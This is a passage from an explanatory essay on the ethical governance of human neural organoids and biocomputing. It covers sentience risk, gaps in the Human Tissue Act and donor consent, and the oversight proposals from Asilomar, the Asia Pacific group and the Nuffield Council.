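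This is a serious problem for Koplin and Savulescu's fetal comparison and for a list of brain regions. It affects the brainstem rule less, because that rule requires a working brainstem or an artificial substitute. But the rule still relies on what brainstems do in animals, so it would miss an organoid that became sentient in a new way. Birch replies that the rule was never meant to cover every case.

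Savulescu returned to these questions in 2026 with Huang, Luo and colleagues in *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research*. They say the main difficulties include the limits of reasoning from similarity and the tension between demanding evidence and acting before it arrives. They also warn of "ethics dumping", in which researchers move contentious work to countries with weaker rules. They propose a graded system that changes as evidence accumulates, with safeguards in proportion to the risk and closer international coordination. Regulators would still need a way to assign an organoid to a grade, and for now they would have to rely largely on the similarities that Huang and colleagues distrust.

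### A thousand devices or fifty mice

An expected-value calculation shows how strongly decisions about using cultured neurons depend on the probability that they are sentient. Suppose a laboratory could test a treatment on either 50 mice or 1,000 devices, each holding one culture. Assume that all the mice would suffer, that each culture has a probability p of being able to suffer, and that any culture able to suffer would suffer as much as a mouse. The expected number of suffering cultures is then 1,000 × p. Suppose also that a safeguard costing $200 per device, or $200,000 in total, would prevent all suffering in the cultures.

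| Probability p | Expected number of suffering cultures | Less expected suffering without the safeguard | Cost of the safeguard per expected case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | Devices | $200,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | Devices | $200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | Devices | $20,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 50 | Equal | $4,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | Mice | $2,000 |

The laboratory should prefer the devices if p is below 5% and the mice if it is above. If a culture could suffer only a tenth as much as a mouse, the threshold would rise to 50%. If the test needed 100,000 devices, the threshold would fall to 0.05%. The cost of preventing one expected case differs by a factor of 100,000 between the top and bottom rows, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between them.

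The averages also don't show how the risk is distributed. Because the cultures are nearly identical, probably either all of them can suffer or none can. A probability of 1% then means a 99% chance that no culture suffers and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Someone especially keen to avoid large disasters might pay for the safeguard even if the average cost seemed too high.

Birch doubts that anyone can put precise, agreed probabilities on an organoid's sentience, and expects review boards to weigh the risks only in broad terms. His threshold also lets them set aside systems that aren't candidates for sentience, which in practice treats a very small probability as zero. Without some threshold, concern for bacteria could overwhelm every other moral concern. A litre of seawater contains roughly a billion bacteria, and if each had a one-in-a-million chance of suffering, the expected number suffering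 would be 1,000. The threshold may seem harder to defend as the number of devices grows, since a billion devices with the same chance would give an expected 1,000 suffering cultures, but that reasoning would apply equally to the bacteria. The drawback of a threshold is that people may ignore a small risk that turns out to be real.

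## Ethical oversight: the rules in force and the proposals

Most laws that affect neural organoids predate them and deal with embryos, donated tissue or laboratory animals. A laboratory may therefore need permission to collect a donor's cells or to put an organoid into a rat, but it usually doesn't need permission to grow the organoid, connect it to a computer or rent it out.

### What binds a laboratory now

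The Human Tissue Act 2004 is the main law on donated tissue in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament passed it after scandals over hospitals that had kept patients' organs without proper consent. It requires consent for storing human cells and using them in research, and the Human Tissue Authority licenses the places that do this. The Act excludes material created outside the body, so it covers a blood sample but not the stem cells that a laboratory makes from the blood, or the neurons and organoids grown from those cells. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics finds this gap unsurprising, because Parliament had no reason to think about organoids in 2004.

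The same gap exists for embryonic stem cells. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority regulates research on embryos, but its authority ends once a laboratory has turned an embryo into a line of stem cells. A committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank then reviews projects that use such lines. The bank has no statutory powers, though, and its committee doesn't cover reprogrammed cells.

The law on animals is much stricter. In Britain, transplanting an organoid into a rat requires separate licences for the researcher, the project and the premises. These rules protect the rat, but the organoid has no legal protection before the transplant.

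Germany bans the creation of embryos for research and allows the use of embryonic stem cell lines only if they date from before May 2007, but neither rule applies to reprogrammed cells. In the United States, oversight depends heavily on who pays. Federal funding comes with strict conditions, and researchers with private money can do a wider range of work. Universities have review boards for research on people, committees for animal research and, in some cases, special committees for stem cell research. A company that buys reprogrammed cells, uses no animals and takes no federal money may be able to avoid all these committees.

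China has gone furthest. In April 2025 its national science ethics committee issued what the Nuffield Council believes are the first ethics guidelines specifically for organoid research. They call for specialised review committees and for monitoring neural organoids for signs of consciousness by several methods, including recordings of electrical activity. They set no numerical thresholds, so a committee would have to interpret such recordings without a validated cutoff.

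The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, are the nearest thing to an international rulebook. The 2021 version divides research into work that scientists need only report, work that needs specialised review, and work that they should not do. According to Stanford University's report on the Asilomar conference, organoids that stay in a dish need only reporting, however complex they are. In the guidelines, the society says there is no current evidence of "issues of concern" such as consciousness or pain, but tells researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature or as laboratories join them together. The society updated the guidelines on embryo models in 2025 and kept this passage on organoids. It can't punish anyone, but its guidelines have force in universities because funders often require researchers to follow them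 and journals check that they have.

In a 2021 report on neural organoids, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged them extremely unlikely to have awareness or feel pain in the foreseeable future, and recommended revisiting the question as the science advanced. But the academies write such reports only when somebody pays for them, and participants at Asilomar doubted there would ever be another.

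### From a blood sample to a rented processor

Suppose a woman in Leeds gives blood for research. A laboratory turns it into stem cells, and a bank supplies some of these to a company abroad. The company grows neurons from them on a chip and rents the neurons out over the internet. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark run businesses of this kind.

| Step | Who has to review it |
|---|---|
| The woman gives blood | The Human Tissue Authority sets the consent rules and licenses the establishment |
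| A laboratory makes stem cells from the blood | No statutory regulator |
| A bank sends the cells abroad | The bank itself |
| The company grows neurons on a chip | The company, subject to the law where it works |
| A customer runs an experiment | The customer's employer, if it has a review process |

After the donation, British law doesn't require anyone in this chain to ask what the neurons are for. The bank is in the best position to ask, but the Nuffield Council heard that British banks may feel unable to refuse an overseas request even when the research would raise serious ethical concerns in Britain. Once FinalSpark has the cells, its customers may be the only people who know the purpose, because the company doesn't require them to disclose how they intend to use the organoids.

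Some customers who rent neurons, such as the Bristol team that tested organoids on Braille, work at universities, which have ethics committees. But British researchers don't generally have to register basic research with their institutions, so a university may not know that a member of staff is renting neurons. Hobbyists who rent them have no institution to review their work.

The contrast with animal research is partly justified, because a mouse is far more likely to suffer than a flat culture. But protecting the tissue is only one reason to ask what it will be used for. The donor may object to some uses, and a few could be dangerous. Stanford University's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026) raises the question of whether someone could test bioweapons on organoids. A remote customer who can only send electrical pulses couldn't do this, but someone with physical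 access to human neural tissue might.

In Britain, an inventor can patent organoids made from reprogrammed cells if they meet the usual requirements for a patent, such as being new and having an industrial use. A company could therefore hold exclusive rights to a kind of human neural tissue that no regulator oversees.

### What donors agree to

Donors usually give generic consent, which covers many kinds of research without naming them. For example, donors may be told on a consent form that their tissue "may be used to create cell lines". That wording covers a study of Alzheimer's disease and may also cover training neurons grown from those cells to play a video game.

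Participants at the Asilomar conference listed uses that might trouble people who otherwise support stem cell research. Some donors might object to creating brain tissue, and others only to transplanting it into animals. Biocomputing could offend people who believe it violates the dignity of human tissue or creates a hybrid of human and machine. Donors might also worry that an organoid keeps some of their memories. This is implausible, since a blood cell doesn't store memories, but the worry could still affect whether someone wants to donate.

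Privacy is a more realistic worry. The Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group warns in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* that research on a donor's cells could reveal a risk of neurological disease, which others might use to discriminate against the donor. With a rented processor, the risk depends on the kind of access. A remote customer sees the neurons' electrical spikes, while the company holds cells containing the donor's whole genome.

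The two main alternatives to generic consent are tiered and dynamic consent. With tiered consent, the woman in Leeds could tick a box for medical research and leave the box for computing empty. With dynamic consent, the bank would contact her about each new use, and she could agree or refuse. Both give her more control, but dynamic consent is expensive and works only if the bank can still find her years later. Some donors also don't want to hear from researchers again.

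Evidence about what donors want is mixed. In a British public dialogue in 2017, some participants thought these more detailed forms of consent could discourage them from taking part. In an exercise across several European countries, most participants wanted some limits on broad consent and wanted to know who would own the tissue and how any profits would be shared.

Consent is hard to withdraw. If a donor changes her mind after a laboratory has made stem cells from her blood and sent them to 20 other laboratories, nobody can realistically get them all back. Laboratories also don't routinely keep information about the source of a cell line, so they may be unable to tell which cells are hers.

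The Nuffield Council advises that consent should, where possible, be explicit about commercial use, genetic analysis, animal research and clinical applications. The list does not include computing, but the Council also recommends that consent forms mention any use of neural organoids that people can realistically envisage. Computing qualifies, because companies already sell computing with neurons. Adding a sentence about it would take little effort, but it would not help people who have already donated, whose cells laboratories can keep and use indefinitely.

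### Ethicists inside the research team

The organoid intelligence programme's founding statement, the Baltimore Declaration, came out of the February 2022 workshop and was published in 2023. The signatories called on scientists to explore computing with brain organoids while addressing the ethical implications. From the start, the programme's leaders proposed to address these through "embedded ethics", in which ethicists work alongside the scientists throughout a project, identify problems as they come up and consult the public.

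An embedded ethicist can influence an experiment while the team is still planning it. For example, if a team planned to add a pain pathway to a computing device, the ethicist could ask whether the task needed one. An outside committee might see the plan only after the team had worked on it for a year. But an embedded ethicist has no power to stop the work, and may depend on the team for a salary, information and perhaps joint publications. The arrangement is therefore more useful as an addition to independent review than as a replacement for it.

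### The call in *Science* and the Asilomar conference

In November 2025 Sergiu Pașca, whose laboratory made the pain assembloid, and the Stanford law professor Henry Greely published an article in *Science* with 15 co-authors. They called for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide, the progress of this field". Stanford University's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* explains that people who had tried to write specific guidelines had struggled to keep up with the science.

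The conference took place the same month at Asilomar, where scientists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Participants included scientists, lawyers, patient advocates, journal editors and philosophers, among them Peter Godfrey-Smith. They concluded that a new system should do five things:

- Watch publications, conferences and funding for new capabilities.
- Bring scientists together regularly with ethicists, patients, policymakers and others.
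- Write practical guidance on matters such as consent and animal welfare.
- Advise local committees on difficult cases.
- Study public attitudes and help people take part in decisions.

They wanted something permanent because of a more recent precedent, the guidance on editing the genes of human embryos that several organisations produced from 2015 onwards. The guidance overlapped but did not fully agree, no single body was responsible for following developments, and attention then moved to newer topics.

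Participants also discussed what should trigger mandatory review of an organoid rather than just reporting. They suggested combinations of size, complexity and function, and signs such as sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli and evidence that the tissue represents its own internal states, but they set no thresholds. Some of these signs are already common if interpreted loosely. The San Diego organoids that Trujillo and colleagues recorded had rhythmic activity in 2019, and any culture that can play Pong responds to stimuli. A useful trigger would have to be more specific, or committees would spend their time reviewing routine experiments.

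Stanford University's conference report does not settle whether the proposed oversight body should be a new organisation or an existing one such as the World Health Organization, whom it would answer to, or how countries with different values would share decisions. Most of the working groups preferred guidance to binding rules. Some participants thought the body should be ready to recommend regulation if guidance failed, but not regulate anyone itself.

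The report, published in September 2026, proposes an initial two to three years to draft guidelines, set up monitoring and design a permanent organisation. Even if this work had begun at once, it would last until at least late 2028. No international body currently monitors the field, according to Stanford University's summary of the conference.

### The Asia Pacific recommendations

The Asia Pacific group met in November 2024 at the National University of Singapore, which now hosts some of Cortical Labs' computers. The group's consensus paper has six joint first authors, including Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs and Julian Koplin, who proposed the 20-week limit with Savulescu.

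The group recommends better consent, regulation that can adapt as the science changes, and "proportionate responses to consciousness concerns". It suggests measuring morally relevant traits as organoids become more complex, with particular attention to organoids that reproduce the reward pathways needed for suffering. It warns that existing guidelines may be inadequate for systems that combine neurons and computers, and asks whether companies should share profits with other contributors, such as donors.

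Kagan's employer would bear some of the cost of strict rules on biocomputing, so he has an interest in which rules are considered proportionate. He also brings the group direct knowledge of how the devices work. The paper is a consensus among people with different views and doesn't exempt commercial devices, so his interest is a reason to read it carefully but not to dismiss it.

The Working Group argues that flat cultures and organoids differ by degree, because laboratories make them by similar methods and some flat cultures can also develop complex activity. This could support the view that organoids need no special rules, but it could equally support applying any new rules to flat cultures. The Asilomar discussions and the British recommendations are both about organoids and similar three-dimensional models, so guidance that followed those definitions strictly might not cover the CL1,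 the best-known commercial device, which uses a flat culture.

### The British recommendations

In May 2026 the Nuffield Council made nine recommendations for the United Kingdom:

1. The government should prepare options for regulating new biotechnologies by law.
2. Tissue banks, regulators, funders, journal editors and neuroscientists should form an alliance and write guidance on best practice.
3. Tissue banks should refuse overseas requests if the intended use would break British law or accepted ethical standards.
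4. Funders should pay for research on what the British public thinks.
5. Universities and companies should keep a record of all their projects with neural organoids.
6. Banks, institutions, funders and regulators should discuss collecting this information centrally.
7. The Home Office should update its 2016 guidance on putting human material into animals.
8. Institutions and banks should review their consent forms.
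9. Scientists and editors should use standard terms and communicate honestly.

The alliance would also choose which signs of possible sentience should prompt closer review. The Council suggests some starting points, including the complexity of the tissue, a connection to a computer that lets the tissue interact with an environment, and a research aim such as reproducing responses to pain. By these criteria, an organoid that balanced a virtual pole and the pain assembloid would both warrant closer review. That review needn't lead to a ban, because the Council doesn't intend these signs to imply that the research is wrong.

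The Council does not recommend a new law now, mainly because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience and it knows of no other evidence that they need legal protection. It also doubts that Parliament could write a good law at this stage. Acts take years to pass and are hard to change, so one written for today's organoids might not fit the next kind. Early restrictions could block harmless research, but if Parliament waits too long, a scandal could push it into passing a hasty law. The Council therefore wants ministers to prepare options in advance and keep the need for a law under review.

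This reasoning is persuasive about protecting organoids for their own sake, but less so about donors. Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act because people cared about what happened to tissue after it left the body, and the Council accepts that organoids raise some similar concerns, which don't depend on whether an organoid can feel. But deleting the exclusion in the Act would extend the Act to ordinary cell lines, most of which raise no new ethical problem. A narrower change, such as a duty to tell donors that their cells may be used for computing, would avoid this.

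| Proposal | Covers biocomputing? | Who would act | What would trigger closer review | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore Declaration and embedded ethics | Yes, as its main subject | Research teams and their ethicists | The team's own judgement | No |
| *Science* call and Asilomar conference | Yes, as one use among many | An international body, not yet chosen | Size, complexity and function, with no thresholds yet | No |
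| Asia Pacific recommendations | Yes | Researchers and regulators | Measurements of morally relevant traits | No |
| British recommendations | Yes for organoids, unclear for flat cultures | Government, banks, funders, universities and companies | Signs of possible sentience, which the alliance would choose | No |

### Public attitudes and exaggerated claims

Researchers have studied public attitudes to organoids in the United States and parts of Europe, but not in Britain. In an American study by the sociologist John Evans, some participants felt that a metaphysical connection remained between donors and organoids made from their cells. They were also less supportive of transplanting organoids into animals when the researchers called the animals "humanised". European research suggests that people like organoids partly because they could reduce animal testing.

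Greely said in The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation* that people had mostly thought the research was good and important for relieving human suffering. Some people have opposed it. At a neuroscience conference in 2019, a group called Green Neuroscience Laboratory raised concerns that organoids might feel pain.

Patient advocates at Asilomar wanted enough oversight to prevent a scandal that could stop research, but they did not want research to slow down. According to The Scientist, people with profound autism, who make up about 27% of autistic people, are largely left out of these decisions because they can't speak for themselves and their parents don't count as having lived experience.

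These findings mostly concern medical research, and support for it may not extend to computing. Someone who would willingly give blood for Alzheimer's research might object to a company renting out neurons grown from it. Researchers could test this with a survey that describes the same tissue to everyone and changes only its use.

Public opinion also depends on what people have heard. A 2022 analysis of news coverage found that most articles on neural organoids were neutral, while the rest tended towards alarm or exaggerated hope. One headline described a "tiny human brain" with structures that "see" light, although the tissue only responded to light. Other reports said that experiments with organoids and robots created "Frankenstein robots".

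Journalists share the responsibility with university press offices, which want coverage, and researchers, who want funding. The Nuffield Council notes that critics object to scientists' use of the word "intelligence" for organoids, and leading researchers have asked colleagues to stop using terms such as "mini-brains". The Asia Pacific group admits that scientists have at times overstated their findings. This admission is welcome because Kagan is one of the group's lead authors, and the title of his DishBrain paper makes one of the field's most disputed claims.

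Some scientists fear that exaggerated claims about sentient or intelligent tissue will provoke a public backlash, and that the resulting rules will hold up medical research that has nothing to do with computing. Participants at Asilomar suggested that journals could require authors to confirm that their work had passed ethical review, and could set standards for press releases. These measures might help with papers, but they would not have affected the video of neurons playing *Doom*, which Cortical Labs posted without an accompanying paper.

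### Are the proposals too weak for companies?

Most enforcement of these proposals would come from journals, funders and universities. A scientist who ignored the guidance might lose a grant or have a paper rejected. A company that funds its own research and sells access to neurons needs neither grants nor publications, so it could ignore the guidance with few consequences.

The Nuffield Council recognises that private research may have no established ethical review, and it wants the guidance and record-keeping to cover companies. But a company would keep these records itself, and nobody would have the power to inspect them. The Council also recommends that a bank refuse overseas requests for uses that are illegal in Britain or fall below accepted ethical standards. British law doesn't restrict computing with neurons, though, and there are no accepted standards for it yet, so a bank would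 have little basis for refusing until the alliance writes some.

Cell banks could do more through contracts. A bank could supply cells to a company on condition that it asks every customer to state a purpose, records the answers and reports them once a year. If the company broke the agreement, the bank could go to court or stop supplying cells. This wouldn't need a new law, but it would fail if the company recruited its own donors, which is one reason rules for companies may eventually have to be binding.

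### Are they regulating a hypothetical harm?

The usual objection to precaution is that it delays treatments to prevent suffering nobody has shown to exist. This is a good argument against banning flat cultures or requiring a full review of sentience before every experiment, but most of the proposals are much less strict. The Asia Pacific group and the Nuffield Council agree that current organoids are too simple for sentience to be an immediate concern.

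The objection is much weaker against the other recommendations. A donor whose cells end up in a product she would have refused has a real complaint even if the product feels nothing. Exaggerated claims mislead patients. Stanford University's conference report describes concerns about animals that receive transplants as "immediate and concrete".

Growing organoids also harms animals in a less visible way. Matrigel, the gel in which many laboratories grow organoids, comes from mouse tumours. One mouse provides about 6.3 millilitres, enough for 64 to 192 organoids, so a company that used 1,000 organoids grown this way would need 5 to 16 mice. A policy that dealt only with the possible feelings of organoids would overlook these mice, which are more likely to suffer.

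Good records would help settle whether harm to organoids is still hypothetical. One working group at Asilomar complained that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is being done. If companies and universities recorded how large and complex their tissue was, how long it lived and what it was connected to, regulators could see whether it was approaching a state that called for protection. Without those records, regulators would have to rely on published papers and company announcements, which companies have no obligation to produce.
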